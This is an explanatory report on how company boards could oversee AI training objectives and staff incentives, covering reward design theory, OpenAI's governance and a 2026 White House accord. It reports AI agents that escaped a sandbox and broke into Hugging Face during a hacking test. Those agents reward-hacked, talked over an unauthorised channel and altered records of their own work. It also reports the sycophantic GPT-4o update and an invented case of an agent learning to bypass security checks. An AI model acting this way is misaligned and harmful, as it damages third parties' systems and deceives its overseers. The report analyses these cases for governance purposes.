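# Board oversight of AI training: objectives, pay and risks to others

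## What would a board be reviewing when it reviews AI training?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Researchers at these companies choose which behaviour earns a model a high score during training. Executives and directors set the criteria for the researchers' bonuses, promotions and share awards. Every developer, or its parent company, has a board of directors with legal authority over the managers. Board oversight of AI training means that those directors, or people who report to them, examine both the scoring of models and the criteria for rewarding researchers, and have some power to change them.

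The case for board oversight of AI training depends on who a mistake would harm. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people to download. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists it among several such break-ins that year. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI set up the test, so unless OpenAI compensated it for the damage, the break-in created an externality, which is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it and aren't compensated. Shareholders who dislike a company's risks can sell their shares and customers can leave, but outsiders have no such option. The question for the rest of this report is whether people appointed inside a company can restrain risks to people outside it.

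### From raw text to a finished model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (called weights) that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages. In most of these stages, somebody decides what the model should get better at.

Staff first collect and filter data. They remove duplicates and harmful text, and may remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge. They then pretrain a language model on the data. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and an algorithm changes the weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Mathematically, pretraining reduces the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens).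 Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The formula is close to standard across the industry, so developers mostly make choices about the data and the scale. The result is a "base model", which holds a great deal of information but has no settled way of responding to a user.

Post-training may start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a score, called the reward signal, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human feedback or from a grader. With human feedback, raters compare answers, and developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer, because people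 could not rate every answer. A grader, often a simple program, checks the result, for example whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct.

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce. In post-training, people set it at several points:

- They pick the raters and write their instructions.
- They pick the tasks and define what the grader counts as success.
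- They decide how much each score weighs against the others, and what costs the model points.
- They write the specification that ends the process, because developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets it.

These choices matter more than they used to. Earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more data, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

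OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the improved behaviour of its new model, Astra, partly to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. In tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them an opening to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, without the safeguards it puts on released products. Because it had changed several things at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from grading.

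### Incentives for models and incentives for people

The word "incentives" has two senses in this field, and writers often don't say which they mean. Training incentives are reward signals, the scores that a model receives. Staff incentives are the pay, equity, promotion and deadlines that influence the people who build and release the model. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company and promised a report on incentives in the first sense. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the plan. The claims Apollo will check include one that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer's safeguards.

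One can turn into the other, as an invented example shows. A company tells investors that by June its coding agent will finish 80% of customers' tasks without help. The head of product hands the same figure to the agent team and ties the team's bonus to it. The engineers need a reward signal for the next round of reinforcement learning, and the completion rate is already the number on their dashboard, so they write:

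reward = 1.0 × (task finished) + 0.3 × (rater's score, from 0 to 1) − 0.5 × (security check bypassed)

Suppose the agent bypasses a security check and finishes the task, and a rater who sees only the result gives it 0.8. The agent gets 1.0 for finishing and 0.24 from the rating, minus a penalty of 0.5 for the bypass, so its reward is 0.74. On another attempt it stops at the check and asks for permission. The rater gives it 0.9 for being polite, and its reward is 0.27. Training will therefore make the bypass more common until someone raises the penalty above 0.97.

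An engineer with a June deadline set a number in the formula to 0.5, which determined how much risk other people's systems would bear, although nobody in this company had decided that the agent should get round security checks. A pay committee would have seen a bonus target that looked sensible. A technical reviewer might have seen the formula without learning why it gave so much weight to finishing the task. Outsiders would probably have seen neither the target nor the formula, since developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models.

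### What directors do, and who they are

A board appoints and removes the chief executive, sets senior executives' pay, approves strategy and the largest spending, and oversees risk. Its members owe the company legal duties in this work. The board does not run training, and directors usually meet only a handful of times a year, too rarely to make day-to-day decisions about it. Under the monitoring rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A board could not make that decision in time, but it could approve the 30-minute rule beforehand, ask how often staff followed it, and protect the monitoring budget. OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring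 at roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing used to run models rather than adjust their weights) being monitored.

Volume is a problem as well as speed, so directors will see only the few cases that somebody brings to them. KTVU reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before the company announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations.

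Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, groups of directors to whom the full board gives a defined task and powers. Listed companies routinely have committees for audit and pay, and in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to have one for AI risk. These committees draw on independent directors, board members with no management role and no material tie to the company, as the applicable rules define it. The definition concerns whether a director depends on the company or its managers, and under American stock exchange rules, owning shares does not by itself disqualify anyone. An independent director can therefore be free of the chief executive's influence and still gain when the share price rises, so independence is a weak safeguard for people who own nothing in the company.

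A company's legal form affects which interests its directors may consider. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. On paper, those people include the owners of a hacked server. Voting control can work against this balance by making directors depend on one shareholder or group for their seats. A listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors is called a controlled company, and it may skip some independence rules, such as the requirement for a majority of independent directors. Meta is the obvious example among AI developers, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. Meta's board can in principle dismiss him, but he can use those votes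 to replace its members.

### Three decisions a board might review

Reward formulas and rater instructions change constantly, so a board needs fixed points at which to review them. Two recent documents divide a model's development at nearly the same points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) splits a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarises an essay from later that month in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law should require a risk assessment before each new training run, before a company uses a model itself and before commercial release.

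A board would review, among other things, whether to start or continue a training run. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic still carried on with smaller research, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. A board could not review every run, so if it wanted a say, it would have to set a size or capability above which a run needs its approval.

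**Using the model inside the company.** Developers put new models to work on their own coding and research, often before any customer has access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced systems will all be used internally first. This step is easy to miss because there is no launch date or customer contract, and a model that a few researchers are trying out can become one that the whole engineering staff relies on without anyone deciding that it should.

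**Releasing it.** The developer gives outsiders access through a product, through an interface for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights. Companies' own procedures are most developed at this stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found conditions for halting release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Those counts date from December 2025, and some of the policies have since changed. The count of eight is also slightly generous, because NVIDIA's entry consists of a reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

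Public rules also vary in which of the three decisions they cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers all three, because it commits signatories to proceed with development, use or sale only if they find the risks acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but that clause doesn't cover the decision to train.

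### Why a review at release comes too late

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) attributes it to an unreleased model that escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers run untrusted software. The other cases on KTVU's list look similar. In May 2026, Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking ability, by guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Meta's Muse got into another company's systems after a testing contractor misconfigured its environment. None of these intrusions was a disaster, but a committee that met only to approve launches would have had no occasion to prevent them.

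Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards already on its released products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them at the stage where the break-in occurred. Its monitoring also had a gap. It concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every test or training run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI's safety policy also focused more on release than on development. It required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only for models at its "Critical" level of capability. Astra was the first model to get that label, in September, and was not involved in the July incident. For models one level down, the policy required security controls during development but left the main safeguards until release. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian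 and European rules. It applies its risk assessments to models in external use, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets round oversight.

Some harms can occur without the model misbehaving. A thief who copies the weights of a half-finished model gains whatever capabilities it already has, which is one reason *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* calls it hazardous to continue training a capable model without adequate security. The same document argues that certain problems, such as a model that only appears to share its developer's aims, can be found and fixed only during training. By the time a model is ready for release, the developer may also have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, and a director who then objects to the training objective is asking the company to redo much of the work.

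Release still needs its own review, because that is when misuse by customers begins and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Review before pretraining also has a serious weakness, because there is no model to test yet. Directors would have to rely on forecasts and the results of older models, and new capabilities sometimes appear without warning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledges that such documents cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. A review during the run does have a model to test, because developers save copies as training proceeds. Staff can test those copies for the behaviour that the reward signal is producing while there is still time to change it.

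## How do training objectives and staff incentives create risk?

Reward signals and staff bonuses tend to go wrong for the same reason. The people who set them want several things, can measure only some of them, and reward what they can measure. Economists worked out how this affects people long before chatbots existed, and much of their analysis also applies to models, with a few important exceptions.

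### Paying for the task that can be measured

The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). It considers an employer (the principal) who hires a worker (the agent, which in this literature means a person or firm, not an AI system) to do more than one task. Its leading example is a dispute over tying American teachers' pay to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching creative thinking and writing so they could drill whatever the test covered. The supporters would be right if teaching were a single task, but when two tasks compete for the same hours, rewarding one can draw effort away from the other, as the opponents feared.

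A stripped-down version with made-up numbers shows why. A worker spends m hours on a measured task and u hours on an unmeasured one, and earns

wage = β + α × m

where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus rate. Only the total number of hours tires the worker, who is happy to work 10 hours without any bonus. The employer's benefit is m × u, so either task is worthless without the other.

If α is zero, the worker has no reason to favour either task and will follow instructions. Five hours on each gives the employer 5 × 5 = 25. If α is even slightly above zero, the worker earns more for the same effort by moving every hour to the measured task, so u drops to zero. The worker may put in 12 hours instead of 10 because of the bonus, but the employer gets 12 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved more generally that when the job has no value without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this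 type pays a fixed wage, even to a worker who doesn't mind risk. They used this result to explain why homeowners rarely put bonuses for finishing on time into renovation contracts, while clients in commercial construction, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do.

Most jobs are less extreme. Where the worker would put some effort into both tasks anyway, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

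B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is positive when work on one makes the other harder. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in the measurement, so a noisier measure means a smaller bonus.

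The numerator matters more for AI. The bonus should be lower the more valuable the unmeasured task is and the more the two tasks compete. It can reach zero or go negative even when the metric is perfectly accurate (σ² = 0). If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus makes sense.

Besides reducing a bonus, employers can change how they divide work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers do better to split jobs by how measurable they are, with strong incentives for workers whose output is easy to count and weak ones for workers whose output is not. At a frontier developer, that would be an argument for not giving the people who test a model's safety any bonus that depends on its launch.

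### Reward signals as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this theory to reward design in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A robot told to fetch coffee has at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though its designer thinks of them as one. A designer can reward a driving system for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but has no good way to score letting other drivers merge. Following the economic theory, they suggest that it may be better to weaken the reward for speed, or to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

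Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also compared reward design with contract writing, and concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". An ideal contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because the parties can't foresee every case, further drafting takes time and money, and courts can't enforce terms that depend on things no one can verify. Designers of reward signals likewise miss side effects, limit engineering work, and have goals that no known technique can turn into a score. Some gaps are deliberate, because contracting parties expect to renegotiate when they know more, just as developers expect to revise the reward.

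Management may not be able to give directors a correct training objective, so directors can ask which gaps the designers already know about and who decides what to do when another appears. The contract literature separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. Directors have formal authority over training by law, but they have little real authority without information about the reward signals.

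The comparison between paying staff and rewarding a model has limits. A person paid by the box to move boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract doesn't mention it, because of law, reputation and guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. People also have interests of their own when they start a job, whereas designers choose a model's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the reward differs from what the designers wanted.

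The problem is also harder for developers than for employers. An employer can drop bonuses and pay a fixed wage, because most people will still do some decent work. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, since the algorithm learns from differences between scores, and a model that got the same score for everything would learn nothing. Developers can give a bad measure less weight, but they still have to score the model on something.

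### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after changing the reward signals used to train it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. OpenAI published two accounts within days. According to the second and fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and anger and impulsive actions can also hurt people who have never used it.

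An update of this sort combines many changes that staff have tested separately. They wanted this one to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen without anyone intending it, because adding a term to a weighted sum reduces the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same.

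OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account was more cautious and said only that each change may have played a part. Neither reports a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is unknown.

The update went through several kinds of review before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, the same kind of data that the new reward signal came from. Because the model had been trained to win approval, users' approval was weak evidence that it was better.

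The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. It therefore relied on expert testers, staff who spend time with each new model and judge how it behaves, to notice the problem. Some of them said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good metrics. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision. It began returning users to the older version on 28 April.

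Employees gave the press a somewhat different account from OpenAI's. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, cites four employees who said that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The Decoder's summary of the investigation reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success, and that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

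The discrepancy matters for oversight because each account implies a different fix. If OpenAI is right, the company lacked a test and needed to build one. If the employees are right, managers overruled the company's own experts, who had identified the problem, and giving the testers power to stop a release would have helped more than another test.

OpenAI changed its review process in ways that address both possibilities. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. In the first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in training. That should help with flattery that users later regret, but it still measures only what users think and leaves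 out everyone else. These are all changes to management's own procedures, and neither account mentions the board.

### Scoring and the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face offers evidence about models that act over many steps and are usually rewarded for finishing a task. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a separate investigation the same day.

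The agents were working on a hacking test with 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They had begun exchanging messages through a channel that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. OpenAI named reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as a main cause of the incident.

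In both reports, much of the agents' written reasoning concerned the scorer. Most of the agents had already used a shortcut to get the answer the test asked for. From public material about the test, they had inferred that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the extra work earned them no points. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own work, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A director who had read the scoring rules beforehand would not have predicted any of this, because the agents were responding to a check that the rules didn't include.

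An evaluation doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the inclination to cheat probably came from earlier training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible and found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect evaluation code and probe the limits of tools became more common during the run. Training had reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package copied the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI said that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to what happened in July. Its caution is justified because the published account includes no comparison with a similar model trained without that reinforcement.

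METR's report does not confirm that part of the story either. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope. Its three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that METR described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR acknowledged that it had been aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stood by its conclusions.

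The agents in the reports differ from the robot in the vase story, which did not know that vases mattered. Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined in. Of roughly 1,200 agents that used the message channel, about 700 took part in the attack, while some refused on ethical grounds. Models trained on human writing can evidently infer the unwritten terms of a task, but they may not act on them, and signals that reward only completion give them no reason to.

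OpenAI has responded by using more graders that score how a model did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders give credit for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the company is trying to measure the neglected task. This is sensible, but the new score will also have gaps. For instance, a model could learn to declare difficult tasks broken.

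### Deadlines, competition and user numbers

There is less evidence about staff incentives, and most of it is second-hand. The best evidence is OpenAI's admission that it let favourable user data outweigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

Press reports describe two internal messages at OpenAI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the *New York Times* report, in which four employees with access to the company's messaging system described his announcement. They said he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In early December the chief executive, Sam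 Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, defended it at a conference, saying it would help the company focus.

As reported, neither message included an instruction to cut safety work. But the 5% goal is the kind of target that creates risk in the multitask model, because it is easy to measure, has a deadline, and competes for attention with work that is harder to measure and has no deadline. The reports do not establish whether the goal drew effort away from safety.

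Other claims come from unnamed people. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central repeats an older allegation that OpenAI sent invitations to its 2024 GPT-4o launch party before the safety team had run its tests.

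The length of a test is a poor guide to its quality, because automation can do in days what once took months. But Windows Central cites a person who said GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities two months into their work. If so, a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

These accounts all concern one company, and staff who talk to reporters are more likely to be unhappy than those who don't. None of the accounts shows that an employee's shares changed a safety decision. There is still reason in theory to worry about this, because shares gain value from successful launches and lose little from harm to outsiders unless somebody makes the company pay for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, but it doesn't link these failures to deadlines or pay.

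### A committee paper on a user-approval signal

In this invented example, a company wants to add a thumbs-up signal to the training of its chat model, and management sends one page to the board committee responsible for AI risk.

> We now reward each answer with a quality score from 0 to 1, which predicts the judgement of trained raters. We propose to add 0.3 times a predicted approval score, also from 0 to 1, which measures how likely a user is to press thumbs-up immediately after reading the answer. The approval score does not measure whether the answer was true, whether the user still valued it a month later, how users who never vote felt about it, or what it led the user to do to other people. The change would benefit users who want a warmer tone, and also the product team, which proposed it and whose annual bonus depends partly on daily users. It could harm users with mistaken or dangerous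 beliefs and the people around them. In one test, a user planned to accuse a colleague of theft in public, without evidence. A careful answer scored 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while an answer praising the user's courage scored 0.7 and 0.9. The new formula would give the careful answer 0.92 and the flattering one 0.97. Before release, we will run 2,000 test conversations in which the user is wrong or plans something harmful. The current model endorses the user in 6% of them. We will not release the new model if it does so in more than 8%, or if two of our five expert testers object in writing, even if it does well in user trials. The head of evaluation, whose bonus does not depend on user numbers, will decide whether these conditions are met, and only this committee can reverse that decision.

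The committee could question the weight of 0.3 using the paper's figures. The flattering answer is 0.1 worse on quality and 0.5 better on approval, so it scores higher overall at any weight above 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. At a weight of 0.1, the careful answer would score higher, by 0.84 to 0.79. One conversation isn't enough to determine the right weight, since other users may enjoy flattery more, but it gives directors with no technical training a specific question to ask.

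The stopping conditions need to be in place before the user trials begin. When OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts in April 2025, it already had encouraging numbers. The threshold also has to account for sample size, because a rise from 6% to 8% is unlikely to be chance in 2,000 conversations but could easily be chance in 200.

The team that wants the change will often write the first draft of a page like this, and its list of omissions may be incomplete because the team overlooked something or chose not to disclose it. The committee should therefore ask the testers for their own list. It should also insist that the 2,000 conversations use the finished model, with every other planned change included, because each change in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

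## Which board committees exist at AI developers, and what can they stop?

A paper like the one on the user-approval signal is useful only if a board committee receives it and can refuse the request. In September 2026, executives of six American companies promised that each company would have a board committee to oversee the safety of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. OpenAI's committee has a written power to halt releases, while Anthropic relies mainly on a trust that chooses most of its directors.

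### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

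- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as the developer intends), during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
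- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams that run them and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding while telling reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism among the day's terms. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

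Executives signed the accord, but directors decide whether to create a board committee. This hardly matters at Meta, where Zuckerberg has the votes to replace a board that refuses. At OpenAI, the directors can overrule Brockman, the company's president, who made the promise on their behalf.

The committee's powers are also vague. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, and the quoted passages don't define "independent", set a deadline, or give the committee power to stop a training run or a release. Without a stated power to stop anything, a committee that has to see problems fixed must persuade management or get the full board to overrule management.

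None of those passages mentions staff pay or training objectives either. The accord does cover monitoring what a model does during training, but not reviewing what earns it a high score. In the earlier example of a coding agent, monitoring would detect that the agent had started bypassing security checks, but anyone who compared the weights in the reward formula could have predicted this before training began. A committee could ask for the formula, but the quoted text would not require management to volunteer it.

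The third layer gives the companies similar discretion. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two committees could receive equally reassuring reports based on tests of very different difficulty.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation controls the corporation but owns only 26% of it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its commercial operations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring, but agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.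 Most of the commitments that concern the boards are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as it holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, notes that this right is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director, but not to choose the replacement.

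The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has had authority since September 2024 to oversee safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", both at the foundation and at the companies it controls. The memorandum requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

The committee's clearest power is to require the company to reduce a risk, or even to halt a release, when the model is still within the company's own risk thresholds. This matters because thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought to measure. A committee that could act only when a model exceeded a threshold could not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

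However, the memorandum describes the power to stop a release as one the committee already had, so it may well have been available in April 2025. That power was of no use if nobody told the committee about the testers' doubts.

The committee's power over training is less clear. Its approval right covers safety and security practices in model development, which could plausibly include the safeguards for a training run and how staff check reward signals. But the most drastic measure the memorandum names is halting the release of "models or AI systems", and it does not mention stopping a training run. A director who wanted to stop one would have to argue that the approval right extends that far. The contract might settle the question, but OpenAI only has to give it to California's attorney general, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

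When the company's directors decide on safety and security issues, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to members of the Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained.

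This protects people outside the company more strongly than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. The owner of a hacked server is part of humanity, and directors are not supposed to weigh the revenue lost by delaying a launch against her interests. But the rule applies only once somebody has classified a decision as a safety or security issue. A director could easily have seen the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training as an ordinary product improvement, and shareholders' interests would then have counted as usual.

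The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

These meetings include those of the company's compensation committee, which handles executives' pay and consists only of independent directors. OpenAI therefore oversees the two kinds of incentives separately, with a company committee looking at pay and a foundation committee looking at the safety of model development. Kolter can follow both discussions, but as an observer he has no vote on pay.

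His information rights cover only what the company's board receives, so he won't get a reward formula through them if management never shows it to the directors. Another clause might help. It requires the company to give the foundation free access to research, models and employees when the foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. On a generous reading, the foundation could use this clause to obtain a copy of an unreleased model and have an engineer explain how OpenAI trained it.

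The OpenAI Foundation is less independent of the company than having two boards suggests, because the same people sit on both. Around the time of the restructuring, LAist reported that every member of the foundation's board would also serve on the company's board, some as observers. Bret Taylor chairs both. According to a headline on the foundation's website, David Vélez and Robin Vince are joining OpenAI's boards, in the plural.

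Overlap helps the foundation's directors know more about the company's plans, because they attend its meetings. But a director who has approved a launch budget at the company may later have to consider, at the foundation, whether to halt that launch. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The memorandum addresses this with annual training, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, to remind directors who sit on both boards that their duties are to the mission.

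The attorneys general also required that, within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, not sit on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In September 2026, shortly before that deadline, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second foundation director who is not on the company's board.

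Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Unlike most directors, he could read a reward formula and see what is wrong with it. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

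OpenAI's memorandum is an agreement with a state attorney general, so the company can't quietly drop it as it could a voluntary pledge. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco resolves disputes. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. It must also give at least 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to any amendment that would end the foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors. The notice requirements give the attorney general time to react, but not a veto or the power to decide whether a particular model is safe.

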